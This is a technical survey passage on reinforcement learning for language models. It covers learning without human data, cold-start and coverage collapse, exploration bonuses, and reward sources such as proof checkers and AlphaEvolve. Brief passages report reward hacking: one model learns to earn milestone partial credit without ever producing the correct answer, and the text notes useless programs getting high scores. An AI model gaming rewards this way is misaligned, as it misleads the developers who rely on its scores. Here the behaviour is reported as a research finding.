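Sutton (2019) had made a more general argument six years earlier in *The Bitter Lesson*, drawing on 70 years of AI research. He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and more general methods that could use far more computation overtook these programs. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods of discovery, chiefly search and learning, and leave out what people have already discovered.

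It isn't obvious whether language models follow this lesson or go against it. They use enormous computation and a general learning method, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge. The essay mostly criticises knowledge that researchers wrote into programs by hand, and the speech recognisers it counts as a success learned from huge training sets. Sutton now counts language models as both a positive and a negative example, because they improved dramatically with computation but he expects the limits of the internet to hold them back.

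Sutton was blunter in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, where he said that language models start in the wrong place. He argued that they learn what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen as a result. Patel suggested that imitation could still be a useful starting point, because it lets a model get some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton disagreed, saying that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about some truth, and that nothing in ordinary conversation defines the right thing to say. A language model also doesn't change its parameters after an unexpected reply.

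This criticism of imitation alone is reasonable, but a verifier does define a right answer. When Patel pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, but has to learn how the physical world behaves. His objection therefore applies much less to mathematics and programming, where most of the evidence about RLVR comes from, than to an agent that has to run a laboratory.

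Sutton also accepts that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful in principle. He thinks it has always turned out badly in practice, and speculates that this is because researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". His main complaint there is that a language model stops learning once developers release it. Better methods for continual learning could in principle fix this without giving up the initial training on human data.

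### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind to found a London company called Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Its stated aim is a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, from its own experience. *Current Portfolio*, a page by the investor EQT, says that it will do so "without relying on human data". *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for another investor, Sequoia Capital, says more explicitly that there will be no pretraining and no imitation.

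Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo Zero as a precedent, saying that removing human games raised its Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. This overstates the effect of removing them, because AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, had already made more than three quarters of that gain.

Ineffable's news since April has been about building the company. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). None of these announcements included a research result, so the evidence on learning without human data still has to come from games and other groups' experiments.

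### A language model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a pretrained language model but uses no human-written problems in reinforcement learning. The same model proposes problems and solves them. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it is given part of the program, input and output and has to work out the rest. Some of the researchers also worked on Yue and colleagues' study of sharpening.

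Suppose the program sorts a list and adds the two smallest numbers, so that the input [5, 2, 9] gives 7. In one type of task, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the 7. In another, it gets the program and the 7 and has to find an input that works, so [3, 4] is also correct. In the third, it gets several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program. The interpreter checks every answer, so the system needs no answer key.

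The proposer earns a reward only for problems that the solver sometimes gets right. If the solver's average success rate on a problem is s, then

proposer's reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for setting a problem that the solver answers correctly in one of eight attempts, 0.125 for one that it answers correctly in seven of eight, and nothing for one that it always or never solves. This gives the model an incentive to keep setting problems near the limit of its ability. In the curriculum experiments, people or a stronger model set the problems at that level.

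The researchers started one run from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in programming. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks, although the run trained it only on Python tasks. These scores are based on a single attempt per problem, so they don't show whether the training did more than make the model more likely to produce correct answers it could already reach.

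The "zero" in the title applies only to this second stage of training. Qwen2.5 had already learned from human text and code, and the proposer's programs draw on that knowledge. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model, averaging 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for a 14-billion one, but only 3.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Absolute Zero is therefore a way to keep RLVR supplied with problems, and it fits Silver and Sutton's joint position better than Ineffable's.

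A newer result may also support this view. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it found for itself, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark it was not trained on. Whether this supports learning without any human data depends on how the model started out.

### Starting from random networks

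Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, did without the pretrained model too. They started with two small transformers, a *generator* and a *learner*, both with random parameters. The generator writes programs in a very simple language that can still express any computation. A simulated machine runs each program and outputs a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it, as a language model predicts tokens. Any string of instructions is a valid program, so even an untrained generator produces something to learn from.

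The generator trains by reinforcement learning, and the difficulty was finding a good reward. The researchers first considered rewarding sequences that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can make its output as hard as it likes by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They settled on a reward for sequences that would push the learner further in the direction it has already been moving:

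r = | ⟨ ∇L(y), P ⊙ δθ ⟩ |

Here ∇L(y) is the gradient of the learner's loss on the sequence y, which gives the direction in which training on y would change the learner's parameters. δθ is the change in those parameters since the halfway point of the run so far. P rescales each parameter's change using the optimiser's step sizes, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A sequence that the learner has mastered gives a gradient near zero, and noise gives one that is unlikely to line up with the learner's past progress, so both earn little reward. The largest rewards go to sequences that extend something the learner has been learning.

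Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which had contributed to its training. Its prediction error fell steadily as they spent more computation C, following

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where E, A and α are constants fitted separately for each kind of data. Improvement was much slower when the programs came from a fixed random distribution, so the generator's choices mattered. It wrote a program for the Fibonacci sequence within 512 rounds of training, whereas random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000. The learner also picked up simple tasks from examples in its input, and reversed strings with nearly 100% accuracy after seeing enough of them.

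The constant E is the error that would remain however much computation the researchers used. Some of it is unavoidable with this method, because running abstract programs cannot reveal that Paris is the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a particular world must come from contact with it. They see self-play as a possible complement to natural data, and a further test supports this. A network that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random parameters. However, its lead in accuracy had narrowed considerably by then, and the comparison doesn't count the self-play itself.

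Human data had a small influence on the main experiment. The researchers used the learner's error on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, and they picked the reward after trying several alternatives. Training on artificial grammars, which people designed to resemble the structure of language, worked better than self-play for text and code. The largest network had under 25 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as ProRL's model.

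The experiment shows that networks can acquire some generally useful structure without training on human data, but it doesn't show that they can then discover strategies, or anything else, that people didn't already know. The learner predicts sequences and does not pursue goals, and mathematicians already knew the sequences that the researchers recognised in the generator's output, such as the Fibonacci numbers.

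Sutton would probably not count this as learning from experience. In the Sequoia interview, he calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any program that imitates it. Khurram Javed, his cofounder at the start-up Oak Lab, adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth generating. Cowsik and colleagues' reward partly answers Javed's objection, since the generator makes that decision for each program, but Sutton's objection still applies in full.

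### The cold start

The most practical argument for human data is that a system without it would almost never earn a reward on an open-ended task. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a network that picks tokens at random would produce that answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. If a billion billion different answers were acceptable, the network would still succeed only once in 10²⁹ attempts. R1-Zero's whole training run had only a few million rollouts. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because even a game of random moves has a winner.

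On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled the company's early Universe project, in which agents tried to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Rewards were so rare that the agents made almost no progress.

Karpathy had replied to Sutton earlier that month in his post *Animals vs Ghosts*. Sutton often cites animals as examples of learning without a training set of correct actions. Karpathy agrees that supervised learning from correct actions is almost absent in nature, but he argues that evolution has already shaped an animal's brain before it starts to learn. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, far too soon to have learned by trial and error. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on data from the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it sets billions of parameters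 to reasonable values before reinforcement learning begins.

Patel objected during the podcast that evolution gives an animal a way of acquiring knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks pretraining also teaches a model general methods of learning and reasoning, and that the store of facts may even hold the model back. This is a significant concession to Sutton, since it suggests that the ideal starting point would contain much less human knowledge than today's base models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disputes Karpathy's claim that animals use reinforcement learning mainly for things like motor skills. He thinks people use it for intellectual tasks too.

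Even if a system could eventually learn everything for itself, doing so might take a prohibitive amount of computation. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, accepts Sutton's point about babies and animals but argues that imitation saves an extraordinary amount of computation, because a model inherits what evolution and culture have already produced. Patel makes a similar point in a later reply to Sutton, summarised by StationLM, comparing human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation.

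Supporters of learning from experience can answer that an agent that learns to predict what happens next gets feedback from every observation, even if it never earns a reward. Cowsik and colleagues' learner made its progress by prediction alone. Sutton also expects that people will copy trained agents so that later ones continue from what earlier ones learned, but the first agent would have no earlier agent's learning to build on.

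Ineffable's answer seems to be the agent's environment. Huang and Lin describe its superlearner as acting "in a world built to teach it", which could begin with tasks easy enough for random attempts to succeed. But if people design that world, their design may bring back much of the human knowledge that Ineffable leaves out of the training data. The agent's skills must also carry over to the real world, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents succeeded in simulators but never made this transition.

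## How far the starting model limits what trial and error can find

Training on human text means a language model doesn't have to begin trial and error from scratch, but it may also limit what the model finds later. On the sharpening view, reinforcement learning can't find strategies beyond those already in the base model, while the opposing view treats the base model as only a starting point. Both views are consistent with the same mathematics, and which one fits depends on how many attempts a developer can run.

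### The best policy under a penalty

The usual penalty for moving away from the base model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. For a single prompt, training then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π₀ is the base model, r(y) is the reward for response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both sums run over all possible responses.

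At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. This means that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every response, since otherwise it would pay to move probability towards the response with the higher value. Rearranging gives the best policy:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

So the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). With a reward of 1 for correct responses, 0 for wrong ones and β = 0.1, each correct response gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to each wrong one. The result depends heavily on where the solution started:

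| Chance of a correct solution under the base model | Best policy, β = 0.2 | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | under 0.0001% | 0.002% | 33% |

If the penalty for departing from the base model has a weight (β) of 0.1, a solution that the base model finds once in 1,000 attempts becomes nearly certain after training, while one that it finds once in a million stays rare. But developers can change this limit by choosing a different β, and many recipes now omit the penalty, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*.

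If the starting model gives a solution a probability of exactly zero, the probability stays at zero whatever the value of β. But language models rarely assign exact zeros, because the last step of their calculation gives every token a positive probability. Zeros arise mainly when a sampling rule discards unlikely tokens, as happened in Yue and colleagues' tests.

In practice, the limit comes from the number of attempts training would need. The formula describes the best policy but doesn't account for the training needed to reach it, and training can reward a solution only after the model has produced it. If DeepSeek had used all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's rollouts on one problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts, it could have expected about five successes, not counting any improvement during training.

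### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose a solution requires ten decisions, and the model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the model gets all ten right about once in 10 billion attempts, which would take nearly 1,900 runs the size of R1-Zero's. But if training can reward each decision in turn, the model needs about ten attempts to find the first correct decision, another ten to find the second, and so on, for a total of about 100.

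The number of attempts needed depends mainly on the longest stretch without a reward. With a reward after every second decision, the model needs about 100 attempts for each of five stages, or about 500 in total. With rewards only halfway through and at the end, it needs about 100,000 attempts for each of two stages.

These figures assume that something can recognise a correct decision immediately, before the outcome of the attempt is known. They also assume that the model keeps repeating the correct decisions it has learned while it searches for the next one, and that each new decision still has a 10% chance when the model reaches it. The 100 attempts cover only finding each correct decision once, and a model usually needs many successes before it repeats a decision reliably.

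Tree search gave AlphaZero this kind of feedback for every move. The partial credit in the Manufactoria experiment was cruder, since it scored only finished programs.

Practice on other problems can also reduce the number of attempts needed. If it raises the chance of getting each of ten decisions right from 10% to 50%, the model gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, even if it is rewarded only at the end. A larger base model may start with better odds on each decision, which has the same effect.

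### When rewards come only at the end

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, March 2026) proves results that show the same contrast in a simplified language model. The model writes answers of N tokens, choosing each from k options. Its internal features are fixed, so training adjusts only the final layer. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and the results assume that some setting of the final layer scores every correct token above the alternatives by at least a margin γ.

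If the base model gives the correct answer a probability α, training with a right-or-wrong reward can raise this to 1 − ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of answers that the verifier has to check is about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

This is feasible when α is reasonably large. But a model that picks tokens at random has an α of 1/k^N, so for prompts where the base model does little better than chance, the computation required can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

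The average error over all prompts depends on how the base model does on its worst ones. Suppose it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of solving each of the hardest 5% of problems and about a one-in-100 chance on the rest. Training can reduce the error to 10% with about 100 attempts, multiplied by a factor that depends on γ. Reducing the error to 3% requires progress on the hardest problems, which takes at least 10,000 times as many attempts.

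Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do substantially better with only the base model and a verifier of final answers. A better pretraining method doesn't avoid the problem either, because pretraining needs about as many examples to lift the base model above chance on its worst prompts as it would need to solve most of them anyway.

With a reliable reward for every token, finding the right sequence of N tokens with k options each takes at most N × k checks instead of k^N. For ten tokens with ten options each, that is 100 checks instead of 10 billion.

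The researchers illustrated the difference with a small model and 128-token answers. The inputs clustered around 32 points, and for four of these the base model gave the correct answer a probability below one in a trillion. After 4,000 steps with 1,024 attempts each, rewards for final answers had not affected those four, while rewards for individual tokens had raised their average.

The proofs show that some tasks are this hard, but not that typical ones are. Real mathematics problems usually have many correct solutions. A pretrained model also assigns nearly all its probability to a single token at most steps, so the exponent is closer to the number of difficult decisions than to the number of tokens. The step-by-step result also assumes that rewards are always accurate, which is true of few real tasks.

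The researchers looked for the same barrier in Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training. Both it and its base model failed every attempt at the hardest problems in MATH-500, but 64 attempts per problem are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in 1,000 from zero.

### How training can lose a good start

A base model that often finds the best response may come to produce it less often during training. Policy-gradient updates push each response in proportion to how often the model already produces it. Suppose the best response has a probability of 17% and a reward of 1, a near miss has a probability of 70% and a reward of 0.9, and all other responses have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.8. The best response is 0.2 above this average and the near miss only 0.1, but the model produces the near miss four times as often, so the near miss gets about twice the push. The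 update therefore raises the average reward while making the best response rarer.

Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*, and in November 2026 they proved how severe it can be. They constructed a one-prompt problem for which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best response, so sampling a handful of responses and keeping the best would solve it. But the number of updates a basic policy-gradient method needs grows exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the shortfall from the best possible average reward. This happens even with exact gradients, so unlucky sampling isn't the cause.

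A fixed penalty for diverging from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly perfect final policy, but a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the best response has become extremely rare.

This kind of collapse could not occur with one prompt and a right-or-wrong reward, because the average reward would then equal the chance of a correct response. The proof therefore depends on graded rewards, such as partial credit. Partial credit helps a model move towards a rare solution, but it may also train the model to keep giving nearly correct answers.

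The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to keep a strong penalty but regularly replace the reference model with the latest version of the policy. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( t · r(y) / β )

Suppose the reference model is reset to the latest policy after each round of training. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, a solution that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches 2% after the first round and 99.8% after the second. Each round stays close to a policy that already works, and the improvements add up. DeepSeek's training procedures and ProRL both reset the reference model in this way.

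Huang and colleagues proved bounds on the number of attempts and updates that several such methods need, for a simplified model with fixed features and a reward that depends linearly on them. The bound on this work still grows in proportion to how many attempts the base model needs, so it is about 1,000 times as large for a one-in-a-million solution as for a one-in-1,000 solution. Resets can stop training from wasting the base model's coverage, but these theorems don't show that resets can extend it. The researchers leave open when training can do more than amplify what the base model already does.

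### An experiment that varied the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters. They trained models to write an exact film line about life being like a box of chocolates. This task has no value in itself, but it let them measure a model's starting probability directly from 10,000 samples.

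One reward gave credit only for responses that contained the whole line. The other gave partial credit based on how many single-character edits separated the response from the line.

| Model | Before training | After reward for the whole line | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
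| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With the whole-line reward, Qwen2-7B made almost no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line quickly. Qwen3-1.7B started with a success rate about seven times lower and failed to learn the line reliably. At these starting rates, about 25% of Qwen2-7B's groups of eight attempts would contain a success to learn from, compared with 4% of Qwen3-1.7B's.

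The two models also differ in size and family, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the starting probability. A further test better isolates it. The researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate the line some of the time, which raised its starting rate to 14%. Training with the same reward then raised the rate to 98.7%. Although Qwen3-8B was the largest model, it never produced the line and learned nothing from either reward.

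These results do not establish a general threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%. The 0.48% model might have improved with a longer run, since the Manufactoria model improved only after a long plateau. And on a different task, a starting rate near 3.5% was not enough. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which asks how many integer pairs satisfy an equation. A right-or-wrong reward raised its success rate only from 3.9% to 10.2%.

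Partial credit raised it to 92.2%. A 32-billion-parameter language model scored each attempt against five milestones, such as finding the correct relationship between the two unknowns, with more credit for later milestones. Some of the resulting solutions differed from the researchers' intended one. But people who knew the answer wrote the milestones, and they also gave a score of 0.6 to 118, which results from counting one pair twice, instead of the correct 117. This is good evidence that stepwise rewards can overcome a poor start, though nobody could write such milestones for a problem that no one has solved.

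The same experiment may also show a model learning to earn partial credit instead of finding the correct answer. The researchers gave the milestone rewards to a version they had trained to avoid the correct answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the reward for reaching all five milestones or for answering 118, but it never gave the correct answer.

### How training loses variety

A model can only learn from successes if its attempts differ. Researchers measure this variety by *entropy*, which is high when probability is spread over many options and low when one option dominates. A model that chooses evenly between two answers has an entropy of one bit, while one that picks the same answer 99% of the time has 0.08 bits. In *entropy collapse*, training drives entropy close to zero and the attempts become nearly identical. This is one reason a trained model can solve fewer problems than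 its base model when both have many attempts.

The formula for the best policy doesn't explain this collapse by itself, because it multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. Two correct solutions with probabilities of 9% and 1% would keep their nine-to-one ratio. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points to sampling bias, since training can reward only the solutions the model happens to produce. In eight attempts, the model has a 53% chance of producing the common solution at least once and an 8% chance of producing the rare one. If only the common one appears, training treats the rare one like a failure. With β = 0.1, the best policy given that evidence raises the common solution's probability to more than 99.9% and cuts the rare one's from 1% to about 0.0005%.

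Larger groups of attempts can make this worse before they make it better. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group changes the model while missing a rare kind of correct solution. If any correct solution has a probability μ and the rare kind has a probability τ, then for a group of N attempts the chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

If 50% of attempts succeed (μ) and 1% find a rare correct solution (τ), the chance that a group contains both successes and failures but misses the rare solution is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often contain only successes or only failures, which leaves the model unchanged, and very large groups usually include the rare solution. The risk is highest for medium-sized groups, which developers often use to save computation.

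Reinforcement learning can keep reducing the variety of a model's answers even after the model solves every training example. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a small transformer trained with policy gradients to find paths through a network of 100 points. A penalty for diverging from the base model preserved some variety but could reduce accuracy.

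One theoretical analysis found that *Q-learning* avoids settling on one route when another is equally good. It trains a model to predict the future reward of each possible choice, rather than making successful choices more likely, so both routes can keep equal scores. Q-learning needed rewards for individual steps to work properly, though, and developers rarely use it for language models.

### Keeping the search broad

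The simplest remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward, which encourages variety among right and wrong answers alike. Gai and colleagues found that this helps only when a task has many correct solutions. The bonus raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown puzzles, which averaged 15.7 distinct solutions. It lowered it by 6.0% on mathematics problems, which averaged 3.7, and by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5.

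Their own method encourages variety only among correct attempts. A correct attempt earns more if the model was unlikely to produce it, while an unlikely wrong attempt incurs a larger penalty. They compared this method and ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with the base model, in percentage points:

| Attempts per problem | GRPO minus base model | Gai and colleagues' method minus base model |
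|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 64 | +8.75 | +8.27 |
| 1,024 | +5.14 | +6.81 |
| 2,048 | +0.71 | +3.98 |
| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

The base model overtook the GRPO model somewhere above 2,048 attempts but never overtook the other model, whose lead after 8,192 attempts was a small 1.6 points. At high attempt counts, most of that model's benefit comes from keeping solutions that GRPO loses, and much less from finding ones that the base model lacked.

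Plyusov and colleagues give less weight to problems that the model already solves often. In the simplest version, they multiply the update by the share of failed attempts, so a problem solved in seven of eight attempts gets a weight of 1/8 and a problem solved once gets 7/8. For Qwen2.5-7B with eight attempts per problem, this kind of weighting raised average pass@256 on mathematics benchmarks from 64.1% to 70.3%. It also added 3.2 points with DAPO and 3.6 with CISPO, two related algorithms, without requiring more rollouts.

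Both of these methods respond to attempts that the model already makes. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tried to reward unfamiliar ones directly. Rare wording is a poor sign of a new idea, so they used the model's internal representations. They average the activity of the network's last layer over a response to get a list of numbers, h, and add a bonus proportional to

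hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼ hⱼᵀ

The sum on the right runs over all responses in the group, and λI is a small constant term that keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is larger when fewer responses point in the same direction as h, even if the answer is wrong.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem after training with the bonus as it did with 256 after ordinary GRPO. At large numbers of attempts, ordinary GRPO did worse than the starting model, but training with the bonus did not. On MATH problems, the starting model gave lower probabilities to the bonus-trained model's responses than to the GRPO-trained model's, which suggests that the bonus moved training away from pure sharpening. But the starting model may still be able to produce these less likely responses, and the test didn't check whether they contained new methods.

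Tuyls and colleagues also used the bonus without any training, to choose a varied set of responses from a large pool for a verifier to check. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this cut the number of checks before the first correct answer by about half on several benchmarks. In a trial with generated protein sequences, the average fell from 240 checks to 7, although a structure-prediction program did the checking instead of laboratory tests. This selection saves checks, which is useful when they are expensive, but it can't find a solution that isn't already in the pool.

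The strongest models benefited from the method almost every time, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse than with random selection. The method also did worse when the pool came from very high-temperature sampling, probably because incoherent text looks unfamiliar too. To search for something new this way, a model needs representations that distinguish an unusual idea from nonsense, and it acquires most of those in pretraining.

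## Where rewards come from outside games

An exploration bonus can make a model try more unusual approaches, but training reinforces them only if they are scored as good. In Go, the rules determine who won. For most other tasks, developers have to build a way to score attempts, and a model learns from wrong scores as readily as from correct ones.

Scores that come from human opinion are a particular problem for new strategies. Suppose an unfamiliar factory layout would produce more than the usual one, but 80% of the experts who compare the two prefer the usual one. A reward model typically turns such preferences into scores r with the Bradley–Terry formula:

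chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If experts prefer the usual layout to the better one 80% of the time, the usual layout's reward is 1.39 points higher. By the formula for the best policy, with a penalty weight (β) of 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the usual layout against the better one by about a million. A more accurate reward model wouldn't fix this, because it would only predict the experts' mistake more accurately.

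Experts can often recognise a good idea that they would not have had themselves. Their judgement is most likely to fail when an idea's advantage appears only after someone has tried it. Developers therefore look for rewards that depend less on opinion. Proof checkers are the most reliable source of reward, followed by program tests and measured performance, then simulators and experiments, and finally human or model judges.

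### Proof checkers and AlphaProof

Lean is a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The computer accepts even an unfamiliar proof, provided that each step follows. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm to learn from this kind of check.

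AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Some translations were presumably wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement to practise on. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it could learn even when a translation error had made a true statement false.

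For each statement, AlphaProof searched over possible proof steps in Lean, much as AlphaZero searches over moves. Whenever it found a complete proof that Lean accepted, training made the language model more likely to propose such steps, which helped it prove harder statements. It worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the 2024 Olympiad.

AlphaProof continued training during the contest, generating variations of each problem and training on its proofs of them until it could solve the original. A variation might cover only even numbers, only rational numbers, or only numbers below some limit (Rute 2024, citing an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli). When every attempt at the full statement fails, the model may still prove some special cases, and training on those can make the full proof reachable. In the Manufactoria experiment, people had to work out which easier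 puzzles would prepare the model for the hard ones, whereas AlphaProof could generate many variations and learn from those it proved.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped mark the solutions, found one construction non-obvious and well beyond what he had thought programs could do. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas the students had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

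Olympiad problems already have solutions, so this result doesn't show that AlphaProof can find proofs that people haven't already found. The proofs of open conjectures that general-purpose models produced in 2026 are a better test. A proof checker also doesn't verify that a formal statement means what its translator intended, so someone has to check the translation when the answer matters.

### Program tests and AlphaEvolve

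Most useful programs have no proof of correctness, but a computer can run them on test cases and measure their speed. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepMind system that searches for better programs using only such measurements. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator that returns one or more scores.

AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle. It selects earlier programs from a database and gives them to a language model with their scores. The model proposes edits, the evaluator runs the edited program, and promising versions go into the database for later rounds. To save time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and discard programs that fail them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes a later, larger application of AlphaEvolve to mathematics, compares the cycle to natural selection, with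 the language model supplying the variation.

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a method for complex numbers that takes 48, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Anyone can verify the method by expanding its formulas. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 or fewer as an open problem.

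Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. The improvements were new, but they did not come from reinforcement learning on the problems, because the language models' parameters stayed fixed throughout. A model that can only imitate and recombine may still contribute to a discovery if an evaluator selects among enough of its proposals.

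Building the evaluator takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions. Researchers often realize what they should have asked for only after they see a useless program get a high score.

### Training on the problem itself

TTT-Discover adds reinforcement learning to this kind of search. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on each problem. A run had 50 training steps of 512 attempts each, or 25,600 attempts, and cost about $500. Most attempts started from an earlier solution. The program chose that solution with a formula similar to AlphaZero's, but used the best result that followed a solution where AlphaZero uses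 the average.

The training objective favours the best result too. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but someone looking for a record needs only one excellent solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore weight each attempt a with reward R(a) by

w(a) = e^(βR(a)) / (average of e^(βR) over attempts)

and use w(a) − 1 as its advantage, apart from a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Here β controls how strongly the objective favours high rewards, and the program adjusts it during the run.

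This objective can prevent the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues describe. In the earlier example, an ordinary update reinforced a common near miss more strongly than the best response. With β set to 50, the best response gets an advantage of +4.7 and the near miss −0.96, so training makes the near miss rarer.

One of TTT-Discover's discoveries concerns a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The problem is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that, when each number in the second group is subtracted from each number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, but {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce no difference more than once. For large n, the lowest possible count is a fixed fraction of n, and mathematicians try to find that fraction.

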